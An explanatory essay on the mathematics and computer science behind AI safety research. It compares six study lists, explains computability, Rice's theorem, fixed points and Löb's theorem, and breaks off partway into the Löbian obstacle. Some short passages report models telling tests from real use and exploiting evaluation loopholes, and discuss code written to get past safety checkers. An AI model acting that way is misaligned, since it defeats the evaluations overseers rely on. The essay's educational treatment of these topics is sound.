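# Which mathematics and computer science courses prepare someone for AI safety research, and why each subject matters

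## What AI safety research involves, and the study lists written for it

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use (for example, a criminal using a model to write scams or attack a network), malfunctions (a system is unreliable, or its operators lose control of it) and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. One problem in the field is AI alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its designers or users intend. Even a perfectly aligned system could be unsafe, because it could help a criminal.

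*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, groups AI safety research into four areas: assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after deployment, and preparing society for failures that still occur. Much of the last area is work for institutions. The rest of the field relies heavily on mathematics and computer science, and researchers have written study lists for this technical part.

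A newcomer needs three terms to follow that work: agent, neural network and training. An agent is a system that chooses actions based on its observations and goals. A chess program is an agent, and so is a language model connected to a web browser and told to book a flight.

A neural network is a mathematical function that works in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule (such as replacing negative totals with zero) and passes the new list on. In a language model, the text goes in as numbers, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. Large models have billions of weights.

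Training is the procedure that sets those weights. Suppose a toy network has a single weight w, which multiplies its input. The input is 2, the desired output is 6, and w starts at 1, so the network outputs 2 and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. Calculus gives the slope of that error with respect to w, here −16, so raising w a little will lower the error. Raising w by 0.05 × 16 = 0.8 changes the output to 3.6 and the error to 5.76. Repeating this process brings w closer and closer to 3. Developers adjust billions of weights at once in the same way, using an enormous number of examples. They don't write the resulting behaviour down as instructions, and nobody can work it out just by looking at the weights.

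### Three kinds of work

Agent foundations is mathematical research on what ideal or bounded agents can know, prove and choose, including about themselves. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) gives decision theory, bounded rationality, Bayesian inference and embedded agency as examples. Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Researchers in this field work with definitions and proofs about simplified cases, usually without a running system. Nate Soares describes a typical puzzle in *A Guide to MIRI's Research* (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California). The puzzle concerns an agent that values only diamonds and models the world as made of atoms, so its goal refers to carbon atoms. The agent then learns a better physics in which atoms consist of protons and neutrons. Its hard-coded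 carbon detector finds no carbon in the new model, and the agent may start searching for some hidden "true carbon". A mathematician can state precisely, and perhaps answer, the question of how to design an agent whose goals survive such a change of theory, without building anything.

Other researchers study existing networks, and some of them focus on training. A large network has enough weights to memorise every training example, yet it usually does well on new inputs, which classical statistical theory did not predict. This matters for safety because developers can test a model on only some of the inputs that users will give it. Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. For a given input, each layer produces a vector of numbers called its activation. A researcher might collect the activations for many true and many false statements,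 fit a simple classifier (a "probe") that separates the two groups, and then use the probe as a monitor. She might also add a chosen vector to the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes, a technique called steering. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) describes a "pragmatic" branch of interpretability that applies these light tools directly to problems such as detecting hidden goals, instead of trying to reverse-engineer the whole network.

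The remaining kind of work is oversight, testing and guarantees. Researchers want to know what a system can do, and to catch or prevent what it should not do, whether or not anyone understands how it works inside. Evaluations are the most common tool. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* counts 34 papers on testing for capabilities, 13 on testing how well models act autonomously and 11 on testing what they know about themselves and their situation. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. Developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, and Casper and Mindermann warn that human operators may then struggle to verify the oversight. One proposed method is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge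 decides. Formal verification sets a stricter standard: a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, which is a precise statement of what the program is supposed to do.

### Six lists and their authors

The earliest advice on what to study came from people who worked on the theory of agents. In January 2013 Louie Helm, then at MIRI, published a course list for students who hoped to work on "Friendly AI", an older name for AI that reliably benefits people. Helm had first thought this was a programming problem, but he came to think it was mostly a mathematical one, because nobody had yet formalised most of the theory of self-reference and decision-making that he thought such an AI would need. His list covers 22 subjects, from cognitive science to category theory, and several are branches of logic. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, appears only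 in the closing line of further suggestions.

Soares had himself started from Helm's list, and in 2014 he replaced it with a narrower guide, meant to prepare students and professionals from other fields to follow MIRI's open problems. He described the research as "much more like pure mathematics than software engineering or practical machine learning". After a short set of basics, the guide lists papers on six research topics and tells readers to pick one topic. Machine learning was not among the basics in the first version but was added later. According to a 2019 note at the top of the page, the guide had received only light updates since 2015. That note also directs programmers to workshops and engineering jobs at MIRI. A 2022 note adds that MIRI is hiring less and directs newcomers to other resources first.

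Jan Leike wrote *AI safety syllabus* (2016) for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. It is intended for undergraduates in mathematics and computer science and for people changing fields. The syllabus lists machine learning, statistics, reinforcement learning and deep learning first. Reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error from a numerical reward, and Leike thought it "currently the most promising approach for general intelligence". Formal logic, complexity theory and formal methods come last, labelled "more remotely related". In April 2024, 80,000 Hours added a notice to the page saying that the field had moved on substantially.

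John Wentworth, an independent researcher, wrote his *Study Guide* in 2021 for students who want to work on technical problems that nobody yet understands, especially agency and alignment. He says it reflects his own path and suits people who want to do his sort of research. That research is fairly theoretical and borrows models from many sciences, so the guide includes biology, economics, control theory and statistical mechanics. It covers logic only through *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's popular book on self-reference. When a reader suggested a proper logic course, Wentworth answered that the core concepts are important but that proving everything carefully is "extremely tedious".

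The two newest lists are course syllabuses. One is from the Iliad Intensive, a month-long, full-time, in-person course for people with strong backgrounds in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. Its organisers released the materials from the April 2026 cohort that spring. About twenty people helped develop the nineteen one-day modules, which cover alignment, learning, interpretability, agency and safety guarantees.

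Yevgeny Liokumovich of the University of Toronto teaches the Fields Institute's graduate course *Mathematics for AI Safety* from September to December 2026. The course spends ten weeks on topics from trends in AI capability to decision theory, then two weeks on student projects, each of which should aim to contribute something new to the field. It has no formal prerequisites. The Iliad curriculum is first on Liokumovich's suggested reading list.

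The table below compares the lists. "Required" means an author includes the subject among the basics, the prerequisites or the main subjects. "Optional" means an author recommends it as an extra. "Taught" means a course covers or uses it without requiring it beforehand.

| Subject | Helm (2013) | Soares (2014–15, later notes) | Leike (2016) | Wentworth's *Study Guide* (2021) | Iliad (2026) | Fields Institute (2026) |
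|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set theory | required | required | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| Mathematical logic | required | required | optional | popular book only | taught | taught |
| Computability | required | required | optional | absent | required in part | absent |
| Discrete mathematics | required | optional | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| Algorithms and complexity | required | optional | optional | required | required in part | absent |
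| Probability and statistics | required | required | required | required | required | taught |
| Information theory | absent | absent | optional | required | required | absent |
| Decision theory | optional | for one topic | absent | absent | taught | taught |
| Game theory | optional | for one topic | required | required | absent | taught |
| Linear algebra | required | optional | degree advice only | required | required | absent |
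| Calculus | absent | absent | degree advice only | required | required | absent |
| Machine learning | required | required | required | required | required | taught |
| Program verification | required | optional | optional | absent | absent | taught |

Two entries in the table read "in part" because the Iliad organisers ask for "some theoretical computer science" without saying which parts. Liokumovich never names linear algebra or calculus, but he gives two weeks to the geometry of activations and its uses, and students will not get far with that material without knowing what a vector space is. Leike mentions linear algebra and calculus only when he tells undergraduates which mathematics they should know well.

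### From hypothetical designs to trained networks

Probability and machine learning are the only subjects that all six study lists either require or teach. Soares's guide and the Iliad materials differ most. Soares put set theory, computability and logic among the basics. He listed linear algebra under "Other Tools", which he says readers don't need to understand MIRI's active research, and left out calculus. The Iliad organisers expect participants to know linear algebra, calculus, probability and statistics, information theory and deep learning already. Logic is only part of one of the course's nineteen days, "Agent Foundations", which covers self-modifying agents, reasoning under logical uncertainty (uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not had time to deduce) and the newer decision theories. These subjects make up three of the six research topics in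 Soares's guide. Neighbouring days of the Iliad course also cover the theory of agents, including idealised agents and world models.

The most likely explanation is that researchers now study a different kind of system. When Helm and Soares wrote, the advanced systems they worried about did not exist, and nobody knew what such systems would look like, so MIRI's researchers reasoned about hypothetical designs. A common model was an agent that examines the code of its possible successor and tries to prove that the successor will behave well. Studying this model requires logic, which covers what a formal system can prove about itself. Soares granted that theory often follows practical success, but he thought it unwise to rely on that order with systems that might become superintelligent. He wanted a theory of general intelligence before anyone tried to build a generally intelligent system.

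Companies now sell powerful AI systems produced by training, and most of the urgent questions about these systems concern what training has put into their weights. Researchers need linear algebra to read or alter a model's activations, which are vectors, and calculus to understand training, which adjusts the weights by following slopes. They need probability because a language model's output is a probability distribution, and statistics because its test results are samples. Harvard's graduate course on AI safety, *CS 2881R* (Barak, 2025), likewise requires proficiency with proofs, probability and information theory, along with the basics of machine learning.

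The dates don't fully fit this account, though. Helm required linear algebra in 2013, three years before Leike's list gave it no separate entry. Leike put machine learning first not long after Soares had published a guide built around logic, so part of the difference comes from what each expected advanced AI to be. And Wentworth, a theorist of agents, recommends linear algebra and physics but leaves out the logic course. He remarks in the *Study Guide* that researchers' recommendations vary wildly and usually reflect their own paths into the field, which seems right and applies to all six lists.

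Interest in mathematics in general has continued even as the logic requirement has faded. In September, Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that Jacob Tsimerman is starting a Mathematical AI Safety Institute to develop methods for quantifying the risks of AI.

None of the six lists includes evidence that people who followed it did better research than people who did not. The closest evidence is feedback from Iliad's April cohort. Participants were largely happy to recommend the course, though some found the teaching uneven and not everyone was convinced by the choice of topics. The lists are therefore informed opinion, and a reader can check each recommendation only by looking at how the research uses that subject.

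## Discrete mathematics and computability: proof, programs and what no program can decide

Discrete mathematics is the study of objects that come in separate units, such as whole numbers, finite lists and networks of points. A computer program is one of these objects, since its text is a finite string of symbols. Computability theory is the study of which questions programs can answer given unlimited time and memory. The two oldest study lists require computability, while the later ones include little or none of it. One reason to study both subjects is their vocabulary, which is used in the rest of the field. Another is a small group of theorems that people cite to argue that nobody can ever verify that an AI system is safe. That argument is partly right, but it shows less than its supporters often claim, and a reader who knows the proofs can see its limits.

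### Sets, functions, relations, induction and graphs

A set is a collection of objects, such as {2, 3, 5}. Safety researchers use sets to make requirements precise. For example, the rule "never reveal the user's password" divides the set of all programs into those that obey it and those that don't. A function gives exactly one output for each input, as squaring gives 9 for 3. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes an AI agent by a function called its policy. The input is the agent's history so far (the user's request and the results of the programs the agent has run), and the output is its next action.

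A relation is a set of ordered pairs. "Less than" on the numbers 1, 2 and 3 is the set {(1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 3)}. Decision theory starts from a relation that ranks outcomes by preference. An equivalence relation, another common type, sorts objects into groups whose members count as the same. Two programs are equivalent in behaviour if they do the same thing on every input, as when one computes x + x and the other 2 × x. A requirement about behaviour has to treat equivalent programs alike, however different their code looks, which makes such requirements hard to check.

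Induction is a way to prove a statement for every whole number. You prove it for the first number, then prove that whenever it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n². This holds for n = 1 because 1 = 1². If it holds for n, then adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1, which is (n + 1)². Engineers use the same method to prove that a running system stays safe. They show that it starts in a safe state and that no step leads from a safe state to an unsafe one. For an AI system that designs its own successor, the corresponding step would be a proof that a safe version builds only safe versions. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, makes that proof hard.

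A directed graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by arrows. Suppose a warehouse robot can go from idle to moving, from moving to charging and from charging back to idle, while a fourth state, sensor fault, leads to a fifth, collision. If you start at idle and mark every node you can reach by following the arrows, you will mark moving and charging but not collision, so a robot that starts idle never collides. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies graph methods to all 2,744 deterministic models with three states and sorts every one correctly: 1,850 never perform a forbidden action and 894 do. Directed graphs also describe how a neural network's layers connect and, in decision theory, which events cause which.

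### Cantor's table

Georg Cantor showed in 1891 that no list can contain every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Suppose someone claims to have such a list. Its top left corner might look like this:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | **1** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 1 | 0 | **0** | 1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **0** |

The diagonal is 1, 0, 1, 0. Flipping every digit gives 0, 1, 0, 1. This sequence differs from row 0 in column 0, from row 1 in column 1, and from every row n in column n, so the list does not contain it. Adding it to the list doesn't help, because the same method then produces a sequence missing from the longer list.

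Each program is a finite text, so you can list them all by going through the one-symbol texts, then the two-symbol texts, and so on, keeping the valid programs. No list can hold every sequence, so there must be sequences that no program can print. The halting problem provides an example that people care about, which this argument does not.

### The halting problem

In 1936, Alan Turing gave an exact definition of a program, the Turing machine. It has a finite set of instructions and an unlimited tape, on which it reads and writes one symbol at a time. Nobody has found a step-by-step procedure that a Turing machine cannot carry out, so results about Turing machines also apply to ordinary programming languages. A universal Turing machine can run any other program given that program's text as input, roughly as a laptop does.

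Now let each row of the table stand for a program and each column for an input. An entry is 1 if the program halts on that input and 0 if it runs forever. With the entries above, program 0 halts on input 0 and runs forever on input 1. Suppose there were a program H that always halts and correctly gives any entry in the table. A programmer could use H to write another program, D, which works as follows.

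1. D takes a number n and runs H to find out whether program n halts on input n.
2. If H outputs 1, D enters an endless loop. If H outputs 0, D halts.

D's row is the swapped diagonal, which begins 0, 1, 0, 1. But D is a program, so it has a number in the list, say d. On input d, D halts exactly when program d does not halt on input d. Since program d is D, this means D halts on input d exactly when it does not, which is impossible. Cantor's argument showed that a list was incomplete, but this list contains every program by construction, so the assumption that H exists must be false.

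You can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops. If it never halts, running it longer won't show that, and no other method can show it for every such program.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result from halting to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem is that no program can decide, for all programs, whether they have a given property of this kind.

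Suppose a checker could always decide whether a program prints the password on some input. Given any program p and input n, we could write a new program q that runs p on n, discards its output, and then prints the password. This program prints the password if p halts on n, and otherwise runs forever without printing it. Running the checker on q would therefore tell us whether p halts on n, which no program can always determine.

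The general proof replaces "prints the password" with "behaves like g", where g is any program that has the property. It assumes that a program that never outputs anything lacks the property. If such a program has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property, since a checker for one is also a checker for the other.

Rice's theorem covers only a program's behaviour. A checker can easily decide whether a program's text contains a loop. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of checking whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which is also easy to decide.

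Pérez-Acle distinguishes between two kinds of requirement. If a program must never perform a forbidden action, you can confirm every violation by running it, but no method can confirm every case of compliance. If a program must eventually answer every request, no method can confirm every violation or every case of compliance. A finite record covers only finitely many requests, and an unanswered request may still get an answer later. He advises people who write rules to require something that a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts, because a finite record can show whether it did so.

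### Programs that use their own source code

Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem shows that a program can obtain its own text and do anything with it that a program can do with a text. The simplest case is a program that prints itself. Here is one in the language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores text under the name s. That text is a template for the whole program, in which %r marks the gap where the stored text belongs, \n stands for a line break and %% stands for a single percent sign. The second line uses the text as both instructions and data, filling the gap with the text itself and printing the result, which matches the program's two lines exactly.

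A program can do more with its own text than print it. Franco and Gershenson state the theorem in general form: for any program m that takes two inputs, there is a program m* that does on input x what m does on the pair (m*, x). This means you can write a program as if it already had its own source code. Much work in agent foundations depends on this, because it studies agents that reason about their own code or about copies of themselves.

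For any safety checker that never approves an unsafe program, the theorem also yields a safe program that the checker can never approve. Pérez-Acle considers a checker that approves a program only when it finds valid evidence that the program is safe. He then constructs a program that searches for evidence that would make the checker approve the program itself, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. If such evidence existed, the program would find it and perform the forbidden action, so the checker would have approved an unsafe program. The checker never does that, so no such evidence exists, and the program searches forever without doing anything forbidden. Pérez-Acle built such a program for each of four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and each program was under 1,000 characters longer than its checker.

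### What the theorems mean for safety

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses computability theory to argue that strict containment of a superintelligence is infeasible. Using an AI system as the checker doesn't avoid this limit, because an AI system is also a program, and *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) extends Rice's theorem to that case. Restricting an agent to a list of approved tools doesn't avoid the limit either if one of those tools can run arbitrary code. Franco and Gershenson point out that an agent with access to an interpreter can pass it a dangerous program as data while calling only approved tools.

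All of these results concern a single method that gives the right answer for every program. They leave several kinds of guarantee untouched.

A person can often prove that a particular program is safe without a universal checker. For example, the program "print 1 and stop" never reveals a password. But such proofs can be very hard. Pérez-Acle describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem since 1742, is true.

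A programming language can also rule out the difficult programs. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) notes that halting is decidable for some languages expressive enough to write device drivers, and that Rocq, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, restricts recursion so that every program stops.

A checker can also reject any program it cannot verify. The verifier for eBPF, a system for running small extension programs inside an operating system's kernel, does this. It rejects some safe programs as a result, and users tolerate that.

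Pérez-Acle tested how often the problem arises by chance. He generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6 percent were unsafe. Checking only 8 steps of each program missed up to 30 percent of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but checking 128 steps missed none among the programs he could classify. He concludes that the obstacle comes from adversarial programs, not typical ones.

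This is less reassuring for AI safety than for ordinary software. Safety researchers worry about systems that might write code to get past a checker, and such code would not resemble a random sample. Rejecting every program the checker cannot verify still works against an adversary, provided the programs that pass are useful enough. How much useful work those programs can do is an open question that computability theory does not settle.

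### Is alignment undecidable?

Melo, Máximo and colleagues give the best-known recent version of the claim in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025). They assume that a judge already exists, meaning a program that looks at an AI model's input and output and returns true or false. By Rice's theorem, no verifier could determine, for every model, whether the judge would approve its output on every input. Their informal proof uses a model that runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicts.

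One proposal is to build systems that always halt. An ordinary neural network always halts because it does a fixed amount of computation for each input. If its input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and a verifier could in principle try them all. Another proposed method, which takes less computation, is to run the judge on each output as it appears and replace any output it rejects with a harmless one. These guarantees fail for a language model that repeatedly calls itself as an agent, because it may never stop. The proposed remedy is to add a counter that forces it to stop, or a penalty that grows with time until it outweighs any reward.

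The theorem is correct, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that it restates established results. But it concerns arbitrary programs, while a developer wants to verify the particular system she has built, and Rice's theorem doesn't imply that she will fail. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, is more pessimistic about alignment than Melo and colleagues, but he also notes that such results describe the worst case and don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

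The remedy has more serious problems. Melo and colleagues write that once halting is decidable, other properties become decidable too, but halting alone is not enough. Given any program p, we can write a second program that, on input n, runs p for n steps and prints "bad" if p has halted by then and "fine" otherwise. The second program always halts. It prints "bad" on some input exactly when p halts, so no checker can decide in general whether programs of this kind ever print "bad". Franco and Gershenson use nearly the same construction in one of their proofs. If inputs are limited in size, as Melo and colleagues assume in their neural network example, the question becomes decidable because a checker can try every input. But a prompt of forty characters takes up 320 bits, which allows 2^320, or about 10^96, different inputs, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo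 and colleagues concede that exhaustive checking is intractable.

Their growing time cost has a different weakness. It stops the system only if the system maximises the reward minus the cost. That assumes a trained system pursues the objective its designers specified, which is what the paper set out to determine. An external counter is better because it works whatever the system is pursuing. The filter is also sound, but only relative to the judge, which somebody still has to write. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting does not make a system aligned.

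Gumbau Mezquita also objects that the remedy makes finite systems checkable only one at a time, while a system that modifies itself needs a guarantee covering whatever it becomes next. He supports this with Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can list all the logical statements true in every finite structure. The mathematics is standard, but the demand for such a guarantee seems too strong. A developer could check each new version before it runs, or allow only changes that come with a proof. Mathematical logic addresses whether a system can rely on such proofs about its successor.

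A small change in a system's design can make a decidable question about its behavior undecidable. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) considers networks only four units wide. Checking what such a network can output in one pass is decidable, though probably slow in the worst case. If the network runs repeatedly on its own output, it can simulate any program, so the halting problem applies to it. A language model giving a single answer differs from an open-ended agent in much the same way.

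### Why Garrabrant recommends fixed point theorems

A fixed point of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged, such as 2 for f(x) = x/2 + 1. Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, gives two answers when people ask which mathematics they need for agent foundations. The first is to take the introductory class in every subfield, since he found later classes much less helpful. The second, quoted in a 2019 note on Soares's guide, is to "learn enough math to understand all fixed point theorems". He considers the two very similar because these theorems appear throughout mathematics.

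Fixed points matter for agents because an agent is part of the world it predicts. If a prediction influences what happens, it is accurate only when the resulting outcome matches it. An accurate prediction is therefore a fixed point of the function that maps each prediction to its outcome.

William Lawvere's theorem concerns tables like Cantor's, in which the rows and columns have the same labels. If every possible way of filling in a row already appears as one of the rows, then every function from entries to entries has a fixed point, meaning an entry that the function leaves unchanged. This fixed point can be found on the diagonal. Applying the function to each diagonal entry gives a way of filling in a row, which must already appear as some row r. The entry in row r and column r therefore equals the function applied to that same entry.

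Lawvere's theorem is mainly useful for showing what many impossibility proofs have in common. Swapping 0 and 1 has no fixed point, so no square table of 0s and 1s can contain every possible row, which is Cantor's result. Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* restates the theorem using only sets and functions, and derives Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and results in computability from the same scheme. The scheme also covers Kleene's recursion theorem, which implies that for any mechanical way of rewriting programs, some program behaves the same before and after.

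L. E. J. Brouwer proved that any continuous function (one without sudden jumps) from a solid ball to itself leaves at least one point where it was. The same is true of a line segment or a filled triangle. Researchers use this theorem to prove that consistent predictions exist. Suppose a forecaster announces the probability p that an agent will turn left, and the agent, who wants to be unpredictable, turns left with probability 1 − p. If the forecaster may announce only 0 or 1, she is always wrong, just as H was wrong about D. If she may announce any probability, then 1/2 is accurate. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that an accurate forecast exists whenever the agent's response varies continuously with the forecast. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) cites work that derives Brouwer's theorem from Lawvere's.

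Shizuo Kakutani extended Brouwer's theorem to functions that send each point to a set of points instead of a single point. If these sets are never empty, contain every mixture of their members and vary without certain kinds of jump, some point belongs to the set it is sent to. Game theorists need this because a player often has several equally good replies to the other players' strategies. John Nash used Kakutani's theorem in 1950 to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium, a choice of strategies in which everyone is playing a best reply. Researchers in agent foundations later used the theorem to show that an idealised predictor can answer questions about programs that consult it, as long as the predictor may sometimes answer at random.

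Garrabrant describes fixed points as central to how he thinks about agent foundations. The advice to study them is good for that field, but someone who runs experiments on trained models could work for years without needing Kakutani's fixed-point theorem.

### Which parts of the courses to take

From a discrete mathematics course, a student needs sets, functions, relations, proof by contradiction, induction, countable and uncountable sets, and enough about directed graphs to find reachable nodes and cycles. The chapters on counting are useful later, for probability, and number theory can wait.

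A theory of computation course usually begins with finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states, then covers grammars. Automata are worth learning because they are directed graphs and program verification uses them, but a student in a hurry can skim the grammars. The essential topics are Turing machines, the universal machine, the halting problem, Rice's theorem and reductions. A reduction turns a solver for one problem into a solver for another, as the proof of Rice's theorem did with the password checker. Many undergraduate courses leave out the recursion theorem, so anyone heading for agent foundations may have to study it on their own.

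Learning this material takes less work than two full courses. Soares recommends only the first four chapters of a computability and logic textbook. RAISE, a discontinued project that made online lessons for future safety researchers, published a 20-level curriculum in logic, set theory and computability. It introduces diagonal arguments at level 3, the halting problem at level 6 and the universal machine at level 12, and the level on the sizes of infinite sets is optional. According to its introduction, the material is more useful for agent foundations and not useful for machine learning.

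That seems slightly too strong, because people who work on machine learning also have to judge claims about what a safety tool can guarantee. They can stop studying computability after Rice's theorem. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) suggests that in the class after the proof, students look for current products whose advertised guarantees, taken literally, would require a program to decide a non-trivial property of arbitrary programs.

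## Mathematical logic: self-reference and systems that modify themselves

Mathematical logic is the study of formal languages, what makes their sentences true, and what follows from a given set of axioms. It entered AI safety through the question of how a system can safely change itself. An AI system that rewrites its own code, or designs its own replacement, could undo whatever its developers got right. One natural safeguard is to let the system make a change only after proving that the change is safe. Löb's theorem shows that the simplest form of this rule stops a system from approving a successor that follows the same rule, unless the system can work out in advance what the successor will do.

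Helm and Soares required logic largely because of this problem. Researchers have since found partial solutions. Engineers have also built self-improving systems that rely on tests instead of proofs, which raises the question of how much the problem still matters.

### First-order logic, truth and proof

First-order logic is the standard formal language of mathematics. Its sentences use "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬), "if … then" (→), "for every" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). For example, ∀x ∃y (y > x) means that for every number there is a larger one. "First-order" means that ∀ and ∃ range over objects, such as numbers, not over sets or properties of those objects.

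A theory is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the usual theory of the whole numbers. It has axioms for zero, adding one, addition and multiplication. It also has an induction axiom for every property its language can express. That makes infinitely many axioms, but a program can still check whether a given sentence is one of them.

A proof is a finite list of sentences in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A program can check a proof without using the meaning of the sentences, but whether a sentence is true depends on what it is about. Logicians call a collection of objects that satisfies a theory's axioms a model of the theory, and the ordinary whole numbers are the intended model of Peano arithmetic (PA). Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes,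 is either true or false of these numbers, whether or not anyone can prove it. A theory is sound if it proves only true sentences, and consistent if it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can still prove false sentences.

PA also has unintended models, which logicians call nonstandard. We can show that one exists by adding a new name c to the language, along with the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. Any proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, and some ordinary number satisfies all of those, so no proof can reach a contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed that every consistent first-order theory has a model, so PA has a model containing a number larger than every ordinary number.

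Gödel also assigned a number to every sentence and every proof. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation, which PA can describe. We can therefore write a sentence □P in the language of arithmetic that means "some number encodes a proof of P in this theory". For example, if P is Goldbach's conjecture, which is a claim about primes, then □P is the claim that the conjecture has a proof in the theory.

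### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

The diagonal lemma is the source of self-reference in logic. For every formula F(x) with one blank, there is a sentence G such that the theory proves G ↔ F(⌜G⌝), where ⌜G⌝ is the number that encodes G and ↔ means "if and only if". In effect, G means "I have property F".

Let s(n) be the number of the sentence you get by taking formula number n and writing n in its blank. Let B(x) be the formula F(s(x)), let b be the number of B, and let G be B(b). Then G is F(s(b)), and s(b) is G's own number, because G is the sentence you get by writing b in the blank of formula b. The self-printing Python program does the same thing by filling a template with the template's own text.

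If a theory is consistent, has a computable set of axioms and contains enough arithmetic, then its language has a sentence that the theory neither proves nor refutes. This is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the form J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936.

Gödel's example is a sentence G for which the theory proves G ↔ ¬□G, so G means that G itself has no proof. If the theory proved G, it could verify that proof and so prove □G, but it would also prove ¬□G, a contradiction. A consistent theory therefore does not prove G, so G is true. A sound theory does not refute true sentences, so it leaves G undecided. Rosser found a more complicated sentence that the theory leaves undecided as long as it is consistent.

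The second incompleteness theorem is that no theory meeting the same conditions proves ¬□(0 = 1), the sentence that expresses its own consistency.

Helm's course list gives a looser version, in which no finite set of axioms decides every arithmetical statement and no "self-referential" set of axioms can prove its own consistency. The theorems require that a program can recognise the axioms, but there can be infinitely many of them, as there are in PA. If you take every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom, the resulting theory decides every arithmetical sentence, but no program can recognise its axioms. The theory must also be consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its own consistency. Finally, the theory must include enough arithmetic. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that a theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication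 decides every sentence in its language, and some very weak theories prove their own consistency.

### Löb's theorem and its proof

Most people would accept the statement "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then Goldbach's conjecture is true". In 1955 Martin Löb showed that PA can prove this statement only if it can prove the conjecture. In general, if a theory proves □P → P, where □P means that the theory proves P, then it proves P.

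The proof uses three facts about □, which logicians call the derivability conditions. They hold for PA and for any extension of PA with computable axioms.

- **D1.** If the theory proves A, it also proves □A, because it can verify the calculation that checks the proof.
- **D2.** The theory proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), because anyone with proofs of A → B and of A can join them to get a proof of B.
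- **D3.** The theory proves □A → □□A. This is D1 carried out inside the theory.

D1 applies only to sentences that the theory proves. It does not justify A → □A for an arbitrary A, since a true sentence may have no proof.

Now suppose that the theory proves □P → P. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence L for which the theory proves L ↔ (□L → P), so L means "if I have a proof, then P". The theory then proves each of these lines:

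1. L → (□L → P), from the definition of L.
2. □(L → (□L → P)), from line 1 by D1.
3. □L → □(□L → P), from line 2 by D2.
4. □L → (□□L → □P), from line 3 by D2 again.
5. □L → □□L, by D3.
6. □L → □P, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □P → P, which is the assumption.
8. □L → P, from lines 6 and 7.
9. L, because line 8 is exactly what L amounts to.
10. □L, from line 9 by D1.
11. P, from lines 8 and 10.

The second incompleteness theorem is the case in which P is 0 = 1. The sentence ¬□(0 = 1) is equivalent to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, so a theory that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1.

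A version of Löb's theorem also holds for proof searches with a length limit. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies this version to game theory. It shows that if a program cooperates only when it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, two copies of it will cooperate with each other.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose a program controls the valves in a chemical plant. It may take an action only after finding a proof in a theory T that the action is safe, meaning that it won't push the pressure above a limit. One action available to it is replacing itself with a better program that uses the same rule and theory.

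1. Installing the successor is an action, so the program needs a proof in T that the installation is safe.
2. The installation is safe if everything the successor does is safe. The program can't check the successor's actions one by one, because a better program will find actions that the present one cannot foresee.
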